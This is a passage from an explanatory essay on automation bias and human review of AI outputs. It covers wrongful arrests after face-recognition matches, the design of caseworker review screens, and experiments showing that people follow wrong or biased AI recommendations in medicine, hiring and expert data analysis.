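A line-up works best when the suspect is in it for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as a stolen card in his pocket. If he is innocent, he probably looks no more like the offender than the fillers do. But a face search picks a candidate because he resembles the offender, and the police then choose fillers who resemble the candidate. The candidate is therefore likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory, even if he is innocent.

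Line-up evidence is much weaker when the suspect is a look-alike, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a candidate has the 4.5% chance of guilt from the first example, and a witness picks the real offender 80% of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time and an innocent look-alike 60% of the time. If the candidate were an ordinary suspect, being picked would multiply the odds of guilt by 80/10 = 8 and raise the probability to about 28%. For a look-alike, being picked multiplies the odds by only 80/60 and raises the probability to 6%, so an apparently convincing identification would give the police almost no new evidence.

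An officer who compares the candidate's photograph with the footage has the same problem. Independent evidence, such as DNA, payment records or the location of a phone, has to be no more likely to implicate a look-alike than any other innocent person.

By April 2026, the ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler had counted 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches. At least seven involved a line-up. Some of the mistakes should have been obvious. For example, New York police arrested a man eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. These cases show how a search can go wrong, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many searches the police ran and how many mistakes never became public.

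### Three arrests and the lead-only rule

Police forces know that matches can be wrong, and commonly tell officers to treat a match only as an investigative lead. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls it "a strong clue, and nothing more" (Wessler, 2024, *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*). Under this rule, US officers need other evidence to establish probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime.

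Officers cannot follow the rule if they do not know that a name came from a face search. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, until prosecutors in three counties dropped the charges. Her lawyers at the ACLU (2026) describe the investigation in a letter to the Anne Arundel County police chief, quoting the investigators' documents. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search that produced Williams's name. The bank investigator mentioned the face search software to one police department but told Anne Arundel police only that "the impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams".

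The Anne Arundel detective copied that sentence into the police report, compared the bank's pictures with old arrest photographs of Williams and sought a warrant. Soon afterwards, a detective in another county sent an email, copied to the Anne Arundel detective, saying that the identification needed separate verification. Williams's lawyers say the Anne Arundel detective apparently made no further enquiry. They also say Williams had never been to Maryland, and they have produced social media posts that place her in Oklahoma around the time of the crimes. Anne Arundel had no policy on face recognition at the time. A lead-only rule might not have helped, since the memo did not reveal that there had been a search.

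Robert Dillon's case shows that officers can appear to follow the rule and still arrest an innocent man. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. According to the ACLU's complaint, an officer used a phone to photograph surveillance footage on a computer screen, and the sheriff's office apparently ran the face search on those pictures. A sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The restaurant manager then chose Dillon's photograph from a line-up and wrote that she was 100% sure.

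The complaint alleges that the investigating officer left important facts out of the warrant application. The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, which is hard to reconcile with Dillon's address. Dillon had told the officer that he had never visited the city and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the day of the crime, although he could have travelled another way. The officer also allegedly never asked for the restaurant's mobile ordering records, which might have identified the real suspect.

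Prosecutors dropped the case, but the claims about the officers' conduct remain allegations. The police deny that they relied on the match alone. In Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, they say two witnesses picked Dillon, whereas the complaint mentions one. The sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered him a face match as probable cause. The Jacksonville Beach force's written policy also treated matches as leads, but it did not specify what further evidence officers needed, and the line-up they used was built around the match. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports on another innocent man caught up in an investigation by the sheriff's officers.

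In England, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. They held him for almost 10 hours. He told Wilding and Booth that the man in the footage looked about 18 and had lighter skin and no beard. He also said the officers who came to interview him admitted they could see he was the wrong man.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress and told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". They deny that the arrest was unlawful or influenced by racial profiling, saying that officers made their own visual assessment after the software found the match. That assessment relied on the same resemblance as the software's match, and given the location of the burglary, officers should have checked where Choudhury had been. He says he offered evidence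 of work meetings in Southampton that day, but the police took him into custody anyway.

Choudhury was in the database because police had arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and released him without further action. Police now have a second mugshot of him. A false match can therefore make another more likely, much as a biased choice of whom to check can seem justified by its results.

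### The police case and Detroit's new rules

Face search gives the police a place to start when they have a picture and no name. In the first example above, the search raised each candidate's chance of being the offender from one in two million to about one in 22. Detectives could not investigate a million people, but they could find out where 10 or 11 people were on a certain day. Without the software, they might have to circulate the picture and hope that someone recognises it, which also relies on human judgement of faces. Howard and colleagues note that modern algorithms can match unfamiliar faces more accurately than people can. Even Dror and Wertheim, who found that the order of a list affected examiners, considered automated fingerprint search an extremely powerful tool that had helped solve crimes.

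This argument depends on the detectives checking where the candidates were. Wessler thinks the police have repeatedly failed to do this, and favours the bans that more than 20 US jurisdictions have adopted. Detroit instead kept the technology and made its rule more specific.

In 2019, Detroit adopted a policy warning, partly in capital letters, that police should treat a face match only as a lead. In February 2023, its officers nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a false match and a line-up. The police chief later acknowledged that a face search could taint a line-up by introducing the person who looked most like the suspect. In 2024, the city paid $300,000 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020, and agreed to new rules.

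Detroit officers can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a line-up. They also need independent and reliable evidence against a candidate before they hold a line-up. Indiana state law has a similar restriction on line-ups. The ACLU wants Maryland police to go further by refusing face search results from outside organisations.

If the complaint in the Dillon case is accurate, Detroit's rules would have prevented the line-up, because the police had no other evidence against Dillon. The rules would have protected Kimberlee Williams only if the detective had asked how the bank identified her.

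Weak evidence suggests that the rules have worked. The ACLU's lists of known wrongful arrests, which run to the middle of 2026, include three by Detroit police, all from before the settlement. But such cases can take years to emerge. Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest became public only in April 2026. A fall in the number of searches could also explain the absence of new cases. A better test would count Detroit's searches, the line-ups that supervisors refused and the candidates whom detectives cleared.

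Courts may also force police to look for more evidence. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who had allegedly relied on a face match alone to identify him as a cheque fraudster. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He refused, at this stage, to grant the detective immunity from the suit. The ruling does not settle whether a witness's identification of a look-alike counts as corroboration.

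## Designing the screen: rankings, scores, defaults and explanations

A face search produces a list of candidates, but other tools can present their output in many ways. Suppose the benefits office in the earlier example buys a tool that scores 500 claims a week from 0 to 100 for the risk of undeclared income. The tool recommends suspending payments when the score is high. The screen's designer decides which claims caseworkers see first, which they never see, how the score appears and how much work it takes to disagree with the tool.

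### The order of cases

Most designers would put the riskiest claims at the top. Caseworkers would then read those claims expecting to find something wrong, and reach the others when they were tired. Some evidence suggests that attention falls over a session. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three figures and 48 seconds on each of the rest. But the same three always came first, so they may have been harder, or participants may still have been learning the task.

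A ranking also makes small differences look meaningful. Suppose two claims should score 71 and 69, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The gap between the scores then averages 2 points, with a standard deviation of 5 × √2 ≈ 7.1, so the tool ranks the claims in the wrong order about 39% of the time.

*Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) simulated this problem on a larger scale in hiring, adding random errors to the scores of invented candidates whose true order was known. Larger errors moved the ranking further from the true order, but using each candidate's average rank across the plausible scores brought it much closer. The simulation shows how to make a ranking less arbitrary, but it had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would read the ranking more carefully.

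A simple alternative is to group claims that the tool cannot reliably rank against each other, and shuffle the claims within each group. Shuffling also makes it possible to measure the effect of position. If the riskiest claim always comes first, nobody can tell whether caseworkers suspend it because of its position or its contents. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) collected ratings of AI answers to work tasks, and had this problem where it had shown the answers in a fixed order. It showed other raters the answers in random order, estimated the effect of position and adjusted the earlier ratings.

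### Cut-offs and colour bands

A cut-off hides every claim that scores below it, like the threshold in a face search. Suppose 25 of the week's 500 claims involve undeclared income. With a cut-off of 70, caseworkers see 50 claims, including 15 of the 25. With a cut-off of 50, they see 150 claims, including 22 of the 25. With the higher cut-off, caseworkers investigate 35 innocent people instead of 128, but even a perfect reviewer would miss 10 cases. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) calls an AI "restrained" if it avoids false alarms, as the higher cut-off does, and "zealous" if it avoids misses, as the lower one does.

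A caseworker cannot notice a claim that the screen leaves out, whereas Skitka's participants could have noticed the events that their automated aid failed to announce. The office can keep the cut-off and add a random sample of hidden claims to the queue. In the example, checking 45 of the 450 hidden claims each week would find about one missed case a week, so the office would need several months of samples to estimate how many it was missing.

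Colour bands are cut-offs that hide differences between scores rather than hiding cases. A red band that starts at 70 exaggerates small differences around that threshold, as the recruiter's cut-off did, and makes claims scoring 71 and 99 look the same. This objection rests on arithmetic rather than experiments. A bare number such as "71", however, suggests more precision than the model has. Showing a range, such as "64 to 78", would avoid both problems, though caseworkers might find it harder to use.

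### Stated confidence

Many tools also display a confidence score. The score is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that recommendations with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on how people use these figures. The researchers recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI showed its confidence beside each answer. The researchers analysed 409 participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Of these participants, 90 mentioned confidence, and 24 of those had set a cut-off. One wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." Most cut-offs were between 80% and 100%, but one was as low as 65%.

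A personal cut-off like this saves effort but guarantees some errors. If a calibrated tool gives 200 recommendations at 90% confidence, about 20 will be wrong, and a caseworker with a cut-off of 85% will accept all 20. Two caseworkers with different cut-offs can also treat the same claim differently.

In the beer task, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were correct 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of showing the confidence.

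Bansal and colleagues also tested a screen that adapted to the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, the screen explained only the AI's answer. When confidence was low, it also gave the case for the next most likely answer. People agreed with low-confidence answers less often, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

### Preselected answers and the effort of disagreeing

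A designer can tick "Suspend payments" in advance, so that a caseworker who does nothing accepts the recommendation. People often keep preset choices in other settings, such as workplace pensions. A caseworker may also take the tick as the office's official view. Leaving both options blank removes this influence and adds one click.

Disagreeing can also take more work than agreeing, for example if a caseworker can accept a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to override it. Beck and colleagues tested a version of this with 2,784 people, most of whom had done hundreds of online tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly found in it, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. Half of the participants also had to type the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

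The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, because people who had to type a replacement corrected the AI less often and accepted more of its mistakes. But they also rejected fewer of its correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to type a replacement, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

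In a benefits office, making it harder to override the AI's recommendations could do more harm even if overall accuracy stayed the same. Caseworkers would wrongly reject fewer suspensions but wrongly accept more. A wrongly accepted suspension may leave a family without money for food, while a wrongly rejected one may cost the office a few weeks' overpayment.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them, so that people never make more work for themselves by flagging an error. An office could also ask caseworkers for a one-sentence explanation whether they agree or disagree. The experiment tested neither idea. It also didn't test preselected answers, since participants always had to choose for themselves.

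It did show a limit to what layout can achieve. Participants caught 82% of errors in which the AI had apparently misread a digit, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A caseworker who needs to know whether a loan counts as income may need more than a reminder in small print.

### Explanations and the accuracy of the AI

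Explanations are supposed to help people notice when an AI is wrong. A tool might highlight the payments that raised a claimant's score, or explain the score in a sentence. Early studies seemed to support this, because people made better decisions when the AI's output came with an explanation.

Bansal and colleagues noticed a problem with those studies. The AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. Anything that made people agree with it more often, including an empty but convincing explanation, would have improved their results.

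They therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as their participants. With this AI, showing explanations did not improve results significantly over showing the AI's confidence. In the beer and law school tasks, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book review task was a partial exception, where people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious.

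A newer experiment shows how much the result depends on the AI's accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together, and its combined verdict was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the combined verdict. Others also saw written explanations, the two separate verdicts, or both.

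| Addition to the screen | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Rose from 69.9% to 74.6% | Fell from 40.0% to 37.7% (could be chance) |
| Separate verdicts | Rose from 69.8% to 74.7% | Fell from 41.9% to 35.8% |

If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *f* the share of right advice that people follow and *r* the share of wrong advice that they reject, the share of correct decisions is

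*a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Overall accuracy works out to 62.8% without the separate verdicts (0.75 × 0.698 + 0.25 × 0.419) and 65.0% with them. This small rise could be due to chance. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have fallen slightly with the verdicts, from about 56% to 55%. The verdicts made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at spotting its errors. Agreeing was a good strategy in this task because someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, more than the average in any group.

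The separate verdicts changed decisions only when they matched. People apparently took agreement as proof, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts matched or not. In a real system, agreement might indicate accuracy, and people would then be right to give it some weight. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability.

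### Explanations that make checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offered a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If an explanation takes as long to check as the task takes to do, people have little reason to check it.

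In one experiment, 340 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the exit it suggested, and half also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, which took a long time to solve but not to check, it reduced over-reliance. In further experiments, people over-relied on the AI less when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", did not help on a medium maze because they were too laborious to follow.

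Anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong, but a benefits file rarely shows an error so clearly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification however the AI explains itself. A caseworker who reads "Three cash deposits raised the score" learns what influenced the model, but not whether the deposits were income.

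Linking to the evidence may work better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a fictional chatbot's answers.

| What came with the chatbot's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
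| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high because the researchers picked questions that people usually got wrong. Links on their own were the only addition that clearly helped in both columns. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the improvement on wrong answers.

The links were genuine and mostly accurate, which users cannot always count on, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Some of this gap may exist because more careful people open links. People also agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent, so a fluent, consistent explanation of a wrong answer is especially risky.

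### Right judgments that turn wrong

Some people who accept wrong advice would have been wrong anyway, so counting how often people accept it does not show how much harm the advice did. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure. A negative consultation occurs when someone switches from a right initial judgment to a wrong recommendation, and a positive consultation occurs when someone switches from a wrong initial judgment to a right recommendation.

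In one experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI. About half saw which features of each car, such as its age, had influenced the AI. The experiment used data altered so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, the AI's advice hurt a participant's judgment 1.0 times and helped it 0.6 times.

Participants who got explanations rated the AI as somewhat more transparent. In the researchers' statistical model, perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer negative consultations, in which people abandon a right answer (−0.255). But people who found the AI transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and through these two attitudes transparency was linked to more negative consultations (+0.428). The sum, +0.173, suggests that people who feel they understand an AI tend to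 abandon more right answers.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not how transparent people found the AI, and people who like AI may both find it transparent and follow it. The correlation between receiving explanations and negative consultations was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a group of this size.

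### Warning people about the AI's bias

An explanation can also describe the model's faults. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people, who made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible racial bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated. Each participant's accuracy for Black and white prisoners differed by an average of 26.6 percentage points when they decided alone, 16.7 with the recommendations and 11.1 when the chart was added. The chart did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI.

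The shrinking gap may have little to do with the chart. Participants judged 8 cases alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. Someone with no racial bias who judged 60% of cases correctly would still show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers had no significant effect, but the gaps they measured are close to these chance figures. A fair test would use the same number of cases in each condition.

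Most participants in these experiments were also online volunteers with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, specialists did tasks that suited their expertise. The form of the explanation may matter too. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes earlier research on predicting incomes. In that research, showing people similar examples improved their accuracy when the AI was right, while showing them the features behind a prediction tended to increase over-reliance when it was wrong.

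### One benefits claim on two screens

Suppose the tool gives the earlier claimant, whose sister was repaying a loan, a score of 78 because of the three cash deposits. It wrongly recommends suspending her payments, although the sister's letter is in the file. The table shows how two screens could present this claim using the same model and file.

| | Screen that invites acceptance | Screen that invites examination | Has anyone tested the difference? |
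|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The claim is at the top of a ranked list | The claim is in a shuffled group with similar scores | Only simulations of ranking errors |
| Hidden claims | Caseworkers see only scores above 70 | The queue includes a random sample of lower scores | No |
| Score | A red banner | "Risk score 71 to 85" | No |
| Confidence | "90% confident" | "About 1 in 10 recommendations like this one is wrong" | No; Bansal and colleagues studied only percentages |
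| Default | "Suspend payments" is already ticked | Neither option is ticked | No |
| Effort | One click to accept, a form to disagree | One sentence of reasons for either decision | Partly; Beck and colleagues tested extra work for disagreeing |
| Explanation | "Unexplained cash deposits suggest undeclared income" | Links to the three deposits and the sister's letter | Partly; Kim and colleagues compared explanations and links for factual questions |
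| Separate verdicts | "Bank data and spending data both indicate risk" | A note only when the two disagree | Partly; Mishra and colleagues tested showing them every time |

The links are the most promising change, because a caseworker who opened the letter could check the recommendation in a minute or two. They would help only if the tool had found the letter, and a search for signs of undeclared income might miss it. Both screens also show the recommendation immediately. Hiding it until the caseworker has made a decision is a separate safeguard.

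Examining a claim takes time. Kim's participants spent an average of 1.39 minutes on a wrong answer with links and 0.89 minutes on one without. If the second screen added ten minutes to each of the 50 claims above the cut-off, the office would need about eight more hours of caseworkers' time a week. If the office didn't provide those hours, caseworkers would have good reason not to open the letter.

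## When reviewers follow wrong or biased recommendations

A caseworker who never opens the sister's letter will probably suspend the claimant's payments, as the tool recommends. Researchers have measured how often people follow bad advice in medicine, hiring and data analysis. Their figures range from under 10% to about 90%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

### Right answers that become wrong

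In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed studies of computer advice in medicine. They proposed measuring automation bias by negative consultations, or switches from a right answer to a wrong one. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the studies put the rate at 6% to 11%. A better-known finding is that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26% in relative terms. If clinicians working alone made 20 wrong decisions in 100 cases, wrong advice would raise the number to about 25. Writers often credit the 26% figure to Goddard's review, though Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera.

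Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology specialists, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they saw the images again with estimates from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of them. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level required for a common form of DNA sequencing.

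In 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, the specialist moved to the AI's side of that line. The switch was a mistake in 38 cases, or 7% of all assisted judgments, and an improvement in 29. But the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

The 7% figure probably understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 judgments include many in which the AI was right or the specialist was already wrong. If the specialist had been right and the AI wrong in 190 cases, for example, specialists would have switched to the wrong answer in 20% of them. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and specialists often disagree about tumour percentages, so some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway.

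The experiment also measured anchoring. A standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between one's own estimate and the advice that one moves:

weight = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate)

A specialist who first estimates 20% tumour, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 10/20 = 0.5. This compromise moves the estimate above the 25% threshold for genetic testing. If the first estimate was right, the laboratory may now test too little tumour, miss a mutation and steer the patient towards the wrong treatment.

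In a statistical model of all the answers, the specialists' own estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, which raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 negative consultations both with and without the countdown, but their average error was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance. The countdown is also a poor substitute for a hospital backlog, because staff facing a backlog can choose where to save time.

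Low rates also appear outside medicine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The rate of switching to the AI's wrong answer was below 10% in both groups.

### Agreement is not always influence

Studies that count every agreement with wrong advice report much higher rates. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, a study led from Lancaster University, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a hint, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and half of the hints were wrong.

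On average, people agreed with 17.9 (45%) of the 40 wrong AI hints. But many people would have made the same mistakes without a hint. An earlier group that judged the faces unaided was right about 67% of the time. An equally accurate person who ignored every hint would still agree with 67% of the right hints and 33% of the wrong ones.

| | Agreed with right hints | Agreed with wrong hints |
|---|---|---|
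| Expected if people ignored the hints | 67% | 33% |
| Hints labelled as AI | 76% | 45% |
| Hints labelled as human | 76% | 42% |

By this comparison, wrong AI hints raised the error rate by about 12 percentage points, and right ones lowered it by about 9. Overall accuracy with hints was 66%, almost the same as without them. Pearson and colleagues concluded that people used the hints strategically, because they agreed with right ones far more often than with wrong ones. But the first row of the table shows almost the same gap for people who ignore the hints, so the gap is weak evidence that people used them strategically.

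Among people who received AI hints, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. People who received human hints showed no such pattern. However, attitudes were not randomly assigned, and only one of the two attitude scales predicted performance, the one that measured disagreement with negative statements about AI. The finding suggests that people who favour AI may need more checking, but it is too weak to justify choosing reviewers by their opinions of AI.

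People also misjudged how much they relied on the hints. Those who said they had always used them agreed with only about 50 of the 80.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

A reviewer can follow a biased tool without making an identifiable mistake in any single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied this with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 usable résumé-screening scenarios for 16 jobs. Half the jobs were high-status, such as construction manager, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

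Each scenario had résumés for five men, and participants had four minutes to choose three of them. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded scenarios in which a participant chose him. The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT, selected ones that other people had rated as similarly good, and added names and club memberships that indicated race.

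All participants completed the first scenario without AI. The next three, in random order, came with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on how often three real language models favoured white candidates, and also tested the same bias in reverse. The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often participants gave them two of the three places.

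| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| One candidate from each group | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Mostly white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
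| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at statistically similar rates. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices closely matched its recommendations. They resisted extreme bias slightly more, but still chose the group the AI favoured about 85% to 90% of the time.

The four-fifths test from US hiring guidelines shows what this would mean for applicants. Let *p* be the share of scenarios in which white candidates take two of the three places. The selection rate is then (1 + *p*)/2 for white candidates and (2 − *p*)/2 for the others, and the ratio between them is

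(2 − *p*) / (1 + *p*)

When the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, the ratio of non-white to white selection rates was 1.096/1.904 ≈ 0.58. When the AI was moderately biased towards white candidates, the ratio was 0.71. Both are below 0.8, so an employer with these results would have evidence of adverse impact, even though a person made every choice. Without AI, the selection rates were almost equal.

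The experiment made the AI easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could accept a recommendation without lowering the quality of their choices, and choosing three of the four forced them to favour one group. A recruiter with a clear favourite might resist more. Few real recruiters would see candidates so evenly matched, although many have to choose quickly between similar applicants. Participants were online volunteers, but there was no detectable difference in behaviour between those with hiring experience and those without.

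A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white ones. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4% when extreme bias matched a common stereotype about race and status, but by 49.3% when it contradicted the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that familiar bias is easier to notice. They cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on an AI once they noticed its bias.

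### The implicit association test

The experiment also tested a possible remedy, the implicit association test, which many employers use in training on unconscious bias. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. Someone who sorts faster when "white" shares a key with "high status" than when "Black" does is supposed to associate "white" more strongly with high status. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of about five minutes before screening résumés, and others take it afterwards.

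People who took the test first tended to make less stereotypical choices. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black candidates was 13.0% higher and their preference for Hispanic candidates was 12.7% higher. For Asian candidates, the change appeared in low-status jobs, where preference for them was 12.6% lower.

The paper's summary presents the 13% result as evidence of a way to reduce the influence of biased AI, but that evidence is thin. Task order had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant. The researchers also did not report a significant link between taking the test first and following the AI less. The test may have made people think about stereotypes in every scenario, including the one without AI. Their test scores did not predict their choices, so an employer could not use the scores to identify recruiters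 likely to follow a biased tool.

### Judgment calls by experts

Experienced professionals can also defer when there is no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, on data about a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme for farmers. A coin flip secretly decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each step.

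In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the specialists made four analytical decisions: whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use, whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. That figure includes agreement by chance, and chance alone would produce 50%. If the agent settled 72% of the decisions and the specialists split evenly on the rest, they would agree with it in 72 + 14 = 86% of cases.

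In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the specialist had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the study. When the agent disagreed with a view that specialists already held, the specialists switched 60% of the time. In 39% of decisions, specialists neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

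The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A benefits office could have the same problem if a tool suggested which months of income to count and how to treat irregular deposits, because those choices could largely determine the decision even if a caseworker wrote it.

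These specialists were deferring rather than over-relying, because neither option was wrong. The researchers had also instructed the agent to argue for one side, which exaggerates what an ordinary agent does. But KIberblick reports that even without such instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many offices used it, their separate analyses could agree simply because the agent tends to choose the same options.

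### Bias that outlasts the tool

Reviewers can keep an AI tool's bias after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute asked people to classify images of cells in a medical task, with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type of image. People who had used the AI kept making its mistake after the researchers took it away. The participants were not clinicians and the disease was fictional, so they had little knowledge they could use to question the AI's recommendations.

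Glickman and Sharot then studied how such a bias could grow, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). People judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and leaned slightly towards "sad". An AI trained on their answers leaned further towards "sad". New participants who worked with that AI became more inclined to answer "sad", including in the answers they gave before seeing its response. Working with an accurate AI improved people's judgments.

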